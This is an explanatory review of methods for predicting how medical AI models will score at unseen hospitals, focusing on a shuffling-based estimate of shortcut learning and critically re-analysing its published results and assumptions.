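# Estimating how a model will perform in untested environments from internal data alone, and using the estimate to detect shortcut learning

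## Environments, shortcuts and the score to be estimated

Machine-learning models often do worse in a new setting than in the one their training data came from. Several methods are meant to predict a model's score in the new setting using only data from the old one. The problem is common in medicine, where a hospital may have thousands of its own X-rays and none from anywhere else.

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. On other X-rays from the same hospital, the network had an AUROC of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On X-rays from Stanford Hospital, its AUROC was 0.73. The question is whether someone with only the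 Boston X-rays could have predicted the 0.73.

### What AUROC measures

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case (someone with the disease) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Ties count as half.

In an example with five patients, two have the disease, and the model gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.4. The other three are healthy and score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the sick patient scores higher in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the second sick patient had scored 0.2, the model would have ordered only four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

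Read this way, the Boston network puts about 15 pairs in 100 in the wrong order at home and about 27 in 100 at Stanford. (Both figures are averages over the five conditions.)

Because each pair has one sick and one healthy patient, AUROC does not depend directly on how common the disease is, which makes it useful for comparing hospitals with different mixes of patients. But *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for judging image-analysis software, warns that AUROC does not reflect positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. When a disease is rare, that share can be low even though the AUROC is high. So a model could keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still be much less useful there.

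### Environments and shortcuts

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a scanner or the source of a benchmark's questions, whose data are all generated in the same way and follow one distribution. In the X-ray case, Beth Israel Deaconess is the source environment and Stanford is the target. Internal data are labelled cases from one or more source environments, with none from the target. The external score is the model's measured performance in the target environment.

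An environment boundary is the rule that determines which cases belong to the source environment. "Everything from this hospital" is a convenient but rough rule, since wards differ in their scanners, settings and patients.

One common explanation for a drop like the one at Stanford is that the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the source environment but is not part of the intended task and may not predict the label elsewhere. The intended signal is what a correct solution should use, which for pneumonia would be the signs of infection in the lungs.

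In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that the hospital an X-ray came from could serve as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other cases came from the NIH. A random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without therefore usually has one patient from each hospital. A network could easily learn this shortcut, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

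Their pneumonia network, trained on the pooled data, scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same pool. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). At a third site, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. The 0.931 correctly measured performance on the pool, but it was a poor guide to how well the network could detect pneumonia among patients at any one hospital.

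The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It means learning a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. Researchers already knew many such failures under names like "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was picking up on the questioner's face). Geirhos and colleagues argued that these were all the same phenomenon.

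Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what people want the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background is a shortcut if the aim is to recognise the bird, but it would be the intended signal if the aim were to classify by habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The distinction matters for the external score because a correlation that exists in the world has a decent chance of holding in a new environment, while one created by data collection probably won't.

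The survey uses the word "shortcut" only for cases where a model uses the cue. If the word instead means the cue itself, we can ask separately whether a model could learn the shortcut from the data (availability) and whether the model under test uses it (reliance). Evidence for availability is much easier to get than evidence for reliance.

### The quantity wanted

Write P for the distribution of cases in the source environment and Q for the distribution in the target, where a case is an input x with its label y. Let f be the trained model, which stays fixed, and let M(f, Q) be its expected score on cases from Q. For AUROC,

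M(f, Q) = Pr[f(x⁺) > f(x⁻)] + ½ Pr[f(x⁺) = f(x⁻)],

where x⁺ is a random positive case from Q and x⁻ is a random negative case from Q. The task is to estimate M(f, Q) when the only samples at hand come from P. Both x⁺ and x⁻ come from the wrong distribution for that, which is why every method in this area has to assume something about how P and Q are related.

An external score is a noisy measurement of M(f, Q). The Indiana test set of Zech and colleagues had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval around the measured score of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A prediction of 0.77 would have missed that score by 0.045 but might still have equaled M(f, Q) exactly.

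The estimate is for a fixed model f, and may not hold if the same network is retrained with a different random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that training runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that score about the same on P but behave quite differently elsewhere.

### Why a random split cannot reveal a shortcut

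The usual way to test a model is to split the internal data at random, train on one part and test on the other. Cross-validation repeats this by splitting the data into, say, five parts (folds), holding out each in turn and averaging the five scores. Both procedures estimate M(f, P), and they are good at catching a model that has merely memorised its training cases. As D'Amour and colleagues put it, their guarantee covers future data from P, but not data from Q.

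Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A random held-out set has the same pattern, so all three rules work there too. The simple network they trained had learned location, and it did no better than guessing on images where location no longer matched the label.

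A shortcut can raise the score in every fold of a cross-validation. Suppose a hospital X-rays 80% of its sick patients on scanner A and 80% of its healthy patients on scanner B. A model that only recognises the scanner would rank the sick patient higher in 64% of sick-healthy pairs and tie in another 32%, for an AUROC of 0.80. Any random fifth of the data will contain roughly the same proportions, so every fold gives roughly 0.80. Adding patients or folds only makes this estimate steadier. At a hospital with one scanner, all the pairs are ties and the model scores 0.5. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that, in cross-validation generally, biases from data collection spread equally over the training and test folds. Keeping all of a patient's images in the same fold is good practice for other reasons, but it doesn't help here because different patients share the scanner cue.

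Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) report a real example in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*. They trained a classifier on the file properties of a popular set of children's chest X-rays, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, without using any pixels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on sick and on healthy children) was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training pool, but 0.496, which is chance, on the dataset's official test split. The official split could expose the shortcut because it was not a random sample of the same pool. A second classifier could partly distinguish the official split from the training pool, with an AUROC of 0.697, though the released records don't show where the difference came from.

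This shows that models could use the file properties, but it gives very little evidence about whether they do. The pretrained image networks in the same study reached AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97 on the official split, so they were clearly using information that the file properties do not contain.

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) trained four types of model on heart recordings from each of five sources and tested them on the other four. They computed AUROC in two ways, which gives 40 average errors for the cross-validation estimates. Cross-validation was too optimistic in 39 of the 40, by up to 0.24. Shortcuts may not explain all of this optimism, since the sources also differed in their patients and in how doctors assigned the labels.

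The direct remedy is to test the model outside its environment. Geirhos and colleagues called for such out-of-distribution tests to become standard practice. They said that in a good test the distribution has clearly shifted, the task still has a well-defined intended solution, and most current models struggle. The last condition concerns where to spend effort more than whether the test is valid, so a hospital that wants to know how its model will do at one particular clinic can ignore it.

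Even an outside test only catches shortcuts that stop working in the test environment. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared datasets that researchers had used as outside tests for question-answering models. It found that they varied vastly in how well they exposed known shortcuts, and that the training and test datasets shared shortcuts to a large extent. A good external score is therefore stronger evidence that the model works in that environment than that it relies on the intended signal.

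### What the methods know

When there are no external data, methods differ mainly in what information they use besides a single labelled dataset.

Some methods use only internal data. The shuffling estimate of Ong Ly and colleagues scrambles the internal inputs and takes whatever a model can still learn from them as a measure of shortcuts. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) offers a much more tentative method, so far only a proof of principle on a toy problem. Monin trained small networks on handwritten digits with a coloured pixel in the corner that gave away the label, and tested whether quantities recorded during training, such as the loss and the network's confidence, could predict when performance on clean digits was about to fall behind. A simple predictor was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 58% of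 the time when applied unchanged to a different type of network. It predicts whether a gap is about to appear, not the external score. Monin needed the clean digits to build the predictor, but it runs without them afterwards.

Other methods also use information about which environment each internal case came from. If a hospital group has data from four sites, it can train a model on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each site has been the test site. Leinonen and colleagues found that the estimates from this approach had an average error close to zero, though they varied more than those from ordinary cross-validation. The approach only works if the next site differs from the old ones in roughly the way they differ from each other.

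Another group of methods adds a fact or an assumption about the target. The fact might be a summary statistic, such as the share of older patients at the new hospital, which lets an analyst give more weight to the internal cases that resemble the target's. The assumption might be a stated kind of shift. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) drew two subsets from the internal test data, one in which a known cue was no longer associated with the label, and one in which the association was reversed, so that 95% of the cases were combinations that had been rare in training. The estimate is only as good as the stated shift, and someone has to know about the cue beforehand.

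Methods that need unlabelled data from the target are often described as working "without labels", but they use more than internal data. One of them is average thresholded confidence, which *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) includes in a comparison of such methods. It uses labelled source data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 85% of source cases, the threshold is the one that 85% of them exceed. The estimated accuracy on the target is the share of target cases that exceed the same threshold, so if 70% do, the estimate is 70%. To apply this method to the Stanford X-rays, someone in Boston would need the images but not a doctor's labels for them.

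## The shuffling estimate: procedure and results

Ong Ly and colleagues wanted to predict the external score without information about the target or a list of suspected shortcuts. They train a second model on scrambled inputs, attribute any success it has to shortcuts, and lower the original model's score by that amount.

They were mainly concerned with shortcuts that come from how hospitals collect data, such as a slight difference in image contrast that correlates with a diagnosis. A network can learn such a difference even if nobody has noticed it.

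### The procedure

The method trains the same type of model twice.

1. Split the internal data by patient into training, validation and test sets. Train the model in the normal way, keep the version with the best AUROC on the validation set, and measure its AUROC on the test set. This is the source score.
2. Reset the model and train it again with every input shuffled, including those in the validation and test sets. Its AUROC on the shuffled test set is the shuffled-data score.
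3. Subtract the shuffled-data score from the source score and add 0.5.

To shuffle an X-ray, the program moves every pixel to a random position. For an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, it puts the time points in a random order but keeps the channels separate. For written notes, it shuffles the words and the letters within each word. Each input keeps its correct label.

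A shuffled chest X-ray looks like static, with no visible heart, ribs or lungs. But it has as many pixels of each brightness as the original, so its average brightness and contrast are unchanged. If sick patients tend to be scanned on a machine that makes darker images, a model trained on shuffled X-rays can still learn to associate darker images with sickness.

The program draws a new random pixel order for each image on every pass through the data (epoch). If it used one fixed order for all images, each pixel position would still correspond to a particular place in the original image, and a network could learn from that. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, measured the difference on another task, in which networks were trained to identify which of three large photo collections an image came from. Accuracy was 82.0% on intact images, 58.5% with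 a fixed pixel order and 52.2% with a new random order for each image, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The full formula is

P_Est = P_Source − P_DABIS + 0.5,

where P_Est is the shuffling estimate, P_Source is the source score and P_DABIS is the shuffled-data score. (DABIS stands for "data acquisition bias induced shortcut learning".) Adding 0.5, the AUROC of guessing, means that only the part of the shuffled-data score above chance counts against the model. If the shuffled model is merely guessing, the estimate equals the source score. If it does as well as the original model, the estimate is 0.5, which amounts to predicting that the original model will be useless elsewhere.

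Shuffling is only one possible bias transform. Ong Ly and colleagues mention covering the lungs in X-rays as an alternative for a pneumonia model, and the same formula would apply, but all of their reported estimates use shuffling.

### A worked example

One of their source datasets is a public collection of chest X-rays on Kaggle. They used its 3,616 images from patients with COVID-19 and its 10,192 normal images. A network trained on the intact images had an AUROC of 0.99. When they retrained it on shuffled images, it had an AUROC of 0.80, so it could correctly rank about four out of five pairs of one infected and one healthy patient using only pixel brightness.

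The estimate is therefore 0.99 − 0.80 + 0.50 = 0.69. The published figure is 0.68, because the published inputs are rounded.

The target was a set of 10,731 X-rays taken between March and November 2020 at the University Health Network, a group of hospitals in Toronto. The model's AUROC on these X-rays was 0.64. The published errors are 0.04 for the estimate and 0.36 for the source score.

Strong shortcuts in a COVID-19 dataset are not surprising. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) noted that researchers often built such datasets by taking the positive images from one source and the negative images from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicts the label, which they called "near worst-case confounding". But a score of 0.80 doesn't show which cue the shuffled model learned from the Kaggle images, and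 Ong Ly and colleagues did not investigate this.

Other tools can identify a cue if somebody has recorded it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents one called G-AUDIT, which checks how labels relate to recorded properties such as the patient's age, the clinical site and the imaging protocol. But most public chest X-ray datasets don't document their acquisition parameters, exposure settings or preprocessing, according to the review *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Shuffling has the advantage of needing none of this information, but it gives the user only a number and doesn't identify the cue.

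### The datasets and the results

The study used 13 datasets from 207,487 patients. Nine were public and four came from the researchers' own hospital network. They covered five types of data, with a standard model for each:

- **Chest X-rays:** DenseNet-121, an image network, looked for COVID-19 in one pair of datasets and for five other conditions in the rest.
- **CT scans:** a three-dimensional version of VGG, an older image network, looked for interstitial lung disease (ILD), a group of diseases that scar or inflame the lungs.
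- **ECGs:** a small network based on VGG looked for conduction disturbances and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle).
- **Lung sounds:** ResNet-34, another image network, classified recordings as normal or abnormal after the researchers had turned them into images of frequency over time.
- **Discharge summaries:** ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text, predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

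Ong Ly and colleagues used common models rather than designing one for each task. For every source dataset, they found a target dataset with the same type of data and scored only the labels the two shared. When a task had several labels, they averaged the AUROCs.

The table shows all 11 pairs. MIMIC-CXR is the Boston X-ray dataset from the previous section, CheXpert is the one from Stanford, and NIH is the one from the National Institutes of Health. An error is the predicted score minus the external score, so a positive error means the prediction was too optimistic. Some errors differ by 0.01 from what the rounded scores would give.

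| Source → target | Source score | Shuffled-data score | Shuffling estimate | External score (95% interval) | Error of source score | Error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR → CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| MIMIC-CXR → NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 (0.76–0.77) | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (0.77–0.77) | +0.02 | −0.05 |
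| CheXpert → NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 (0.76–0.77) | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| MIMIC-CXR + CheXpert → NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 (0.77–0.78) | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| MIMIC-CXR + NIH → CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 (0.69–0.69) | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| COVID-19 X-rays: Kaggle → Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.63–0.65) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Lung CT: diagnostic → radiotherapy planning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 (0.59–0.73) | +0.29 | −0.06 |
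| ECG: PTB-XL → LUDB | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 (0.62–0.79) | +0.21 | −0.18 |
| Lung sounds: ICBHI → JUST | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 (0.38–0.81) | +0.37 | −0.03 |
| Discharge summaries: MIMIC-III → Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | +0.14 | +0.01 |

The estimate was closer than the source score in eight pairs, tied with it in one, and was further off in two, by only 0.03 and 0.01. Several of the improvements were large. For lung sounds, the estimate cut the error from 0.37 to 0.03.

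Both losses came from the model trained on CheXpert, which did almost as well at the other hospitals as at its own. Its shuffled-data score was 0.57, so the method predicted a drop of 0.07, but the actual drops were only 0.02 and 0.03. The method predicted a drop for every dataset, because every shuffled-data score was above 0.5. Every model did score lower on outside data, so we can't tell how well the method would work for a model whose score didn't drop.

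The estimate was least accurate on ECGs. The shuffled model scored 0.88, nearly as well as the original model's 0.90, so the method predicted an external score of 0.52. The actual score was 0.70. The shuffled model also did better than chance on shuffled ECGs from the target dataset (0.60), so some of the performance that the formula subtracted as a shortcut carried over to the target. The target dataset was also unusual in that all 157 patients had hypertrophy, a conduction disturbance or both. Only 15 did not have hypertrophy, so the AUROC for hypertrophy depends heavily on those 15.

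The external scores vary widely in precision. For the large X-ray datasets, the 95% intervals are at most about 0.02 wide. For lung sounds, the interval runs from 0.38 to 0.81, so the model could be worse than guessing or fairly good. The estimate of 0.57 is close to the measured 0.60, but almost any sensible prediction would have fallen inside that interval. The source data for lung sounds also had few normal recordings, only 35 of 866, so a test set with a fifth of the data would have had about seven.

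By our count, the estimate falls inside the interval around the external score in four of the 11 pairs, while the source score never does. This test is strict for the X-ray datasets, where an error of 0.02 can put the estimate outside the interval. The intervals come from resampling the test cases, so they don't include the variation from retraining the same network with a different random seed.

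The estimate also does not depend on the target, so the Boston model gets the same 0.73 for Stanford and the NIH. This mattered little here because the model's external scores at the two differed by only 0.03. However, the study tested only two models on more than one target, and all of those targets were large American X-ray datasets.

### Pooling hospitals

Training on data from several hospitals is an obvious remedy for a model that has learned one hospital's quirks. Ong Ly and colleagues tried this by training on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together and testing on the NIH images, and by training on MIMIC-CXR and the NIH images together and testing on CheXpert.

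Neither combination removed the shortcuts. Combining MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert gave a shuffled-data score of 0.61, between the separate datasets' scores of 0.63 and 0.57. The model trained on both scored 0.77 on the NIH images, compared with 0.76 for a model trained on either dataset alone.

Adding the NIH images to MIMIC-CXR lowered the score on CheXpert from 0.73 to 0.69. The source score stayed at 0.85, so it did not reveal the drop. The shuffled-data score rose from 0.63 to 0.68, which lowered the estimate from 0.73 to 0.67. In this case, the method correctly predicted that the pooled model would do worse.

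The researchers suggest that the network may first identify which dataset an image comes from and then apply the shortcuts that work there. The earlier pneumonia study shows that this is possible, since its network could identify the hospital almost perfectly. Zeng and colleagues showed that some information about an image's source survives shuffling, at least in photographs. Even when they replaced each photo with its average colour, a network could identify the collection it came from 48.5% of the time.

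Pooling datasets can create a new shortcut when a disease is more common in one of them, as the pneumonia study also showed. About 17% of the images in MIMIC-CXR show an enlarged heart, compared with 2.5% in the NIH dataset (our calculation from the published counts). The pool used only some of the images, but if the proportions were similar, this kind of shortcut might explain why the shuffled-data score went up. The study did not test this explanation.

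Results from only two datasets don't show that pooling always fails. Ong Ly and colleagues cite a COVID-19 project in which a model trained across 20 hospitals generalised well to independent sites. They still recommend keeping some hospitals entirely out of training and using them for validation.

### What "within 4%" means

The paper's main claim is that the estimate predicts external accuracy "to within 4% on average", while the usual approach overestimates it by 20%. Both figures are differences in AUROC, so 4% means 0.04. The researchers averaged the errors for each source dataset, then averaged those results across the nine source datasets, counting each pool as one dataset.

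The 4% is an average of signed errors, so predictions that are too high cancel out predictions that are too low. A method that was 0.20 too high at one hospital and 0.20 too low at the next would have an average error of zero despite being inaccurate at both. The figure shows only that the estimate was a little pessimistic overall.

The table doesn't support reading the claim as a margin of error. The ECG prediction was off by 0.18, and three others were off by 0.05 or 0.06. However, UHN Research's *Predicting Performance of AI Tools*, an article from the researchers' own institution, quotes one of the study's lead authors as saying that the method's predictions have "an accuracy margin within 4% of the actual results".

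The mean absolute error, which ignores the sign, is a better measure. We calculated it from the published table, averaging by source dataset as the paper does, and got about 0.05 for the estimate and 0.19 for the source score. The paper's 0.20 for the source score presumably comes from unrounded figures. The corrected figure for the estimate is only slightly worse than the headline figure, and the large improvement over the source score holds in these data. The ECG pair accounts for 40% of the estimate's total absolute error. Without it, the mean would be 0.03.

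The source score is a weak baseline, however. All its errors are overestimates, and anyone who has read about models failing at new hospitals would lower it somewhat. We also did the rest of the arithmetic here ourselves, using the rounded scores in the table.

Predicting 0.68 for every external score, without looking at the data, would give a mean absolute error of about 0.06, only slightly worse than the estimate's 0.05. The error is small because the external scores all lie between 0.58 and 0.77, so a guess near the middle can't be very wrong. The comparison is slightly unfair, since 0.68 is the average of the external scores and nobody could have known it in advance. Still, a small average error on these datasets is weak evidence that a method can predict which models will do well elsewhere.

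Another simple rule, subtracting the average drop of 0.19 from every source score, gives a mean absolute error of about 0.10, twice that of the estimate. The shuffled-data scores therefore contain some useful information about which source scores to lower most.

### Does the estimate rank the models correctly?

A hospital choosing between models may care more about how they rank than about their exact scores. Across the nine source datasets, the estimate's correlation with the external score is about 0.65. The source score's correlation with the external score is about −0.2, so the models that scored best on source data did, if anything, slightly worse on external data. This is the best evidence that the method improves on a constant guess, which cannot rank models.

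But the correlation of 0.65 is based on only nine points, so its usual 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 0.92. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes nine independent results, and four of them come from overlapping combinations of the same three X-ray datasets. Removing the ECG dataset raises the correlation to 0.89, and removing the two pools lowers it to 0.57.

Those four datasets also account for most of the correlation. Three of them have the highest external scores and the highest estimates of all nine. Among the other five, the correlation is about −0.3, although it becomes positive without the ECGs. So the method may be ranking models by how well they generalise, or it may mostly be separating one group of X-ray tasks from everything else.

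Judging the method by how well it predicts the size of the drop makes it seem more impressive than it should. The predicted and actual drops have a correlation of about 0.88, but the source score alone has a correlation of 0.85 with the actual drop. This is because the external scores are all similar, so models with higher source scores drop more.

Ong Ly and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between the source score and the shuffled-data score, which they take to mean that high accuracy claims may be mainly due to shortcuts. The correlation could also arise because some diseases are easier to detect and leave traces in both the intact and the shuffled data. The team found only a weak rank correlation, 0.24, between the source score and the estimate's error, and concluded that the method suits datasets with a lot of bias as well as those with little. The study used too few datasets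 for a weak correlation to establish that.

A convincing test would need many more source datasets, ideally with several targets each, and some models that generalise well. It would also have to compare the predictions with simple alternatives, such as the average external score from earlier studies of the same task.

### Replication and related evidence

Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the web turned up no replication or criticism of the full estimate by any other group. All the evidence that the formula predicts external scores therefore appears to come from the 11 pairs in the original study.

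*Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024), a master's thesis, provides some independent evidence about the shuffling step. Erukude trained VGG16 networks on shuffled versions of six image datasets. With individual pixels shuffled, accuracy was 38% on a four-class set of lung CT scans (25% for guessing), 40% on a set of everyday photographs (14% for guessing), and 20% on pictures of objects on a turntable (5% for guessing).

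On Imagenette, a set of photographs in 10 classes, the network was right 59% of the time on the intact images but only 10% of the time on the shuffled ones, which is chance. A shuffled-data score can therefore be at chance even when the original model has learned a good deal, which never happened in the medical study. A chance score could mean that pixel colours gave no useful clue to the class, or that the network failed to find one.

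Erukude also tried shuffling larger tiles, and accuracy on Imagenette rose to 28.4% with tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. Tiles of that size still show small pieces of the objects, so this score can't be read as a measure of shortcuts. None of these experiments tests the estimate, since Erukude does not subtract the shuffled score from the original or test the networks on outside data.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which cites Ong Ly and colleagues as a reason to study scanner noise, added artificial noise to CheXpert images so that the noise correlated with the label. When the noise always matched the label in training, an ordinary network detected every positive case in which the noise indicated the correct label and none of those in which it indicated the wrong one. A network trained without the added noise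 detected 81% of the second group. This supports the idea that a model can come to depend on subtle differences in image quality, but the noise was added deliberately. In a hospital's own data, the cue may be much weaker, and the disease may also change the histogram.

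## The argument for the subtraction, premise by premise

The shuffling estimate treats the shuffled-data score, minus chance, as the amount that the original model will lose in the target environment. For this to be right, five things have to be true:

1. Shuffling removes the intended signal, so the shuffled model can learn only shortcuts.
2. The shortcuts that survive shuffling stop working in the target environment.
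3. The original model relies on those shortcuts as fully as the shuffled model does.
4. The contributions of the intended signal and the shortcuts add up, so subtracting the shortcuts' score leaves the score of the intended signal.
5. Nothing else that affects the score changes between the two environments.

Ong Ly and colleagues explicitly assume the first premise, that reliable medical signals lie in how the data are arranged in space or time, not in how often each brightness level or letter occurs.

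Their discussion section names two "key assumptions". The first is that features "suppressed by the bias transform" will not generalise. This looks like a slip, because the method treats the suppressed features as the reliable ones, and the argument depends on the surviving features failing elsewhere. The second is that users make a real effort to train the shuffled model, since a badly trained one would make a biased dataset look clean.

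The remaining premises are mostly implicit. The paper never says that the scores must add up. It mentions that a model may "gravitate" towards an unbiased feature, but only as a possible reason the estimates were too low. It lists other changes between environments as a limitation, such as a hospital switching from CT to MRI.

### What survives shuffling

A shuffled X-ray has the same histogram as the original, and disease can change a histogram. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart makes more of the image white. The researchers scaled their images by the average and spread of the whole dataset, so an X-ray that was whiter than most stayed whiter. A shuffled model could therefore detect some disease without using any shortcut.

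Ong Ly and colleagues also tested their shuffled models on shuffled data from the target environments. A disease's effect on the histogram should still help prediction there, but a scanner's quirks probably won't. The average AUROC was 0.52, compared with 0.73 on shuffled source data. This is the best evidence for the first two premises, because it shows that nearly everything the shuffled models had learned was useless in the target environments.

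The exception was the ECG pair, at 0.60, while the other ten scores were between 0.45 and 0.53. The paper doesn't explain the exception, but one likely reason is that doctors diagnose thickened heart muscle partly from unusually large voltages, and shuffling the time points doesn't change the voltages. Subtracting only the part of the shuffled-data score that failed to carry over gives an estimate of 0.90 − (0.88 − 0.60) = 0.62. The formula gave 0.52 and the measured score was 0.70, so this removes more than half of the error.

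The test could still miss real signs of disease. A network trained on shuffled images might learn the strongest cue, such as a scanner's brightness, and neglect a weaker effect of the disease. It would then fail elsewhere even though the histogram held useful information at both hospitals. The test also requires data from the target, so a hospital with only its own data can't run it and has to assume the premise is true.

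Some shortcuts also work in external data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that a model may find the same shortcuts in both internal and external data. If two hospitals both use portable scanners for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable scanners will do well at both. The estimate of external performance would then be too low, even if the model is undesirable.

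Ong Ly and colleagues raise a harder case, obesity. It is a risk factor for an enlarged heart and may also show in the histogram of an X-ray, so a shuffled model could learn it. They call it debatable whether such a feature is a shortcut, and point out that a model that relied on obesity would lose accuracy in a population without it. To predict the external score, we only need to know whether obese patients at the target hospital are also more likely to have enlarged hearts, not whether the cue is legitimate.

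The same mixture turns up in patient records. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) predicted an enlarged heart with an AUROC of 0.77 from only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The links with age and sex probably hold at most hospitals, while the link with beam direction depends on how each hospital takes its X-rays. If all three leave traces in the histogram, the shuffled-data score doesn't separate them, and the formula subtracts them all.

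### Shuffled text

Text is a difficult case for the first premise because words keep much of their meaning when they are out of order. A film review that contains the word "thrilling" is probably positive, whatever order its words are in.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this on classifiers built from BERT and similar language models. They took examples that the classifiers had got right and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, the classifiers still got between 75% and 90% of the answers right, where guessing would give 50%. On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%.

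In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They tried 100 random word orders for each example, and for 98.7% of the examples, at least one order led to the correct answer. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because one success in 100 tries was enough. The models also didn't ignore word order entirely, since they sometimes got a shuffled example right and the original wrong.

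Both studies shuffled the text only after training, so they measured how much ordinary models depend on word order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, came closer to a shuffled-data score by training models on shuffled examples of each task and testing them on normal sentences. Accuracy was above 80% on three tasks (inference, sentiment and spotting paraphrases), which they took as a sign that words alone are quite useful. In another experiment, they shuffled the words within sentences in a model's general training text but trained it normally on each task. Scores fell by only 3.3 percentage points on average.

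These results don't mean that word order is unimportant. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on shuffled text still picked up some information about the original order. One reason was that earlier studies had shuffled words before splitting them into the smaller pieces that the models read, so each word's pieces stayed in order. They also showed that various other language tasks need word order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) lists several explanations for the small effect of shuffling, including tasks that don't need word order and shuffling that leaves the essential order intact, and notes that none has been widely confirmed.

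A high shuffled-data score on text may only mean that vocabulary matters for the task. For example, a patient whose discharge summary mentions dialysis probably has a higher risk of readmission, whether the hospital is in Boston or Toronto. Ong Ly and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also scrambling the letters within each word, which makes most long words unreadable. Scrambling preserves letter counts, word lengths and the length of the note, and it often leaves the shortest words unchanged. Their shuffled model scored 0.63 on the Boston summaries and 0.51 on the Toronto ones, so what it had learned was of little use in Toronto.

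### Availability and reliance

The shuffled-data score measures the availability of shortcuts, because the model trained on shuffled data has little else to learn from. The formula uses this score to measure the original model's reliance on shortcuts, although that model can also learn from features of the disease.

A shortcut can be available in the data without the model relying on it. Ong Ly and colleagues give the example of a model that detects metal hips on CT scans. A metal hip is so easy to see that the model is unlikely to learn anything about the scanner. But if scanner settings differ between patients with and without metal hips, a shuffled model might learn them and score well above chance. The formula would then predict a drop in performance for the hip detector, even though it doesn't rely on the scanner settings.

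A network can also rely on a shortcut more than its shuffled-data score indicates. The convolutional networks used for X-rays detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, and shuffled images have none, so a network may learn a brightness cue less well from shuffled images than from intact ones. A network may also give a shortcut too much weight, as the star-and-moon network did when it learned location and ignored shape.

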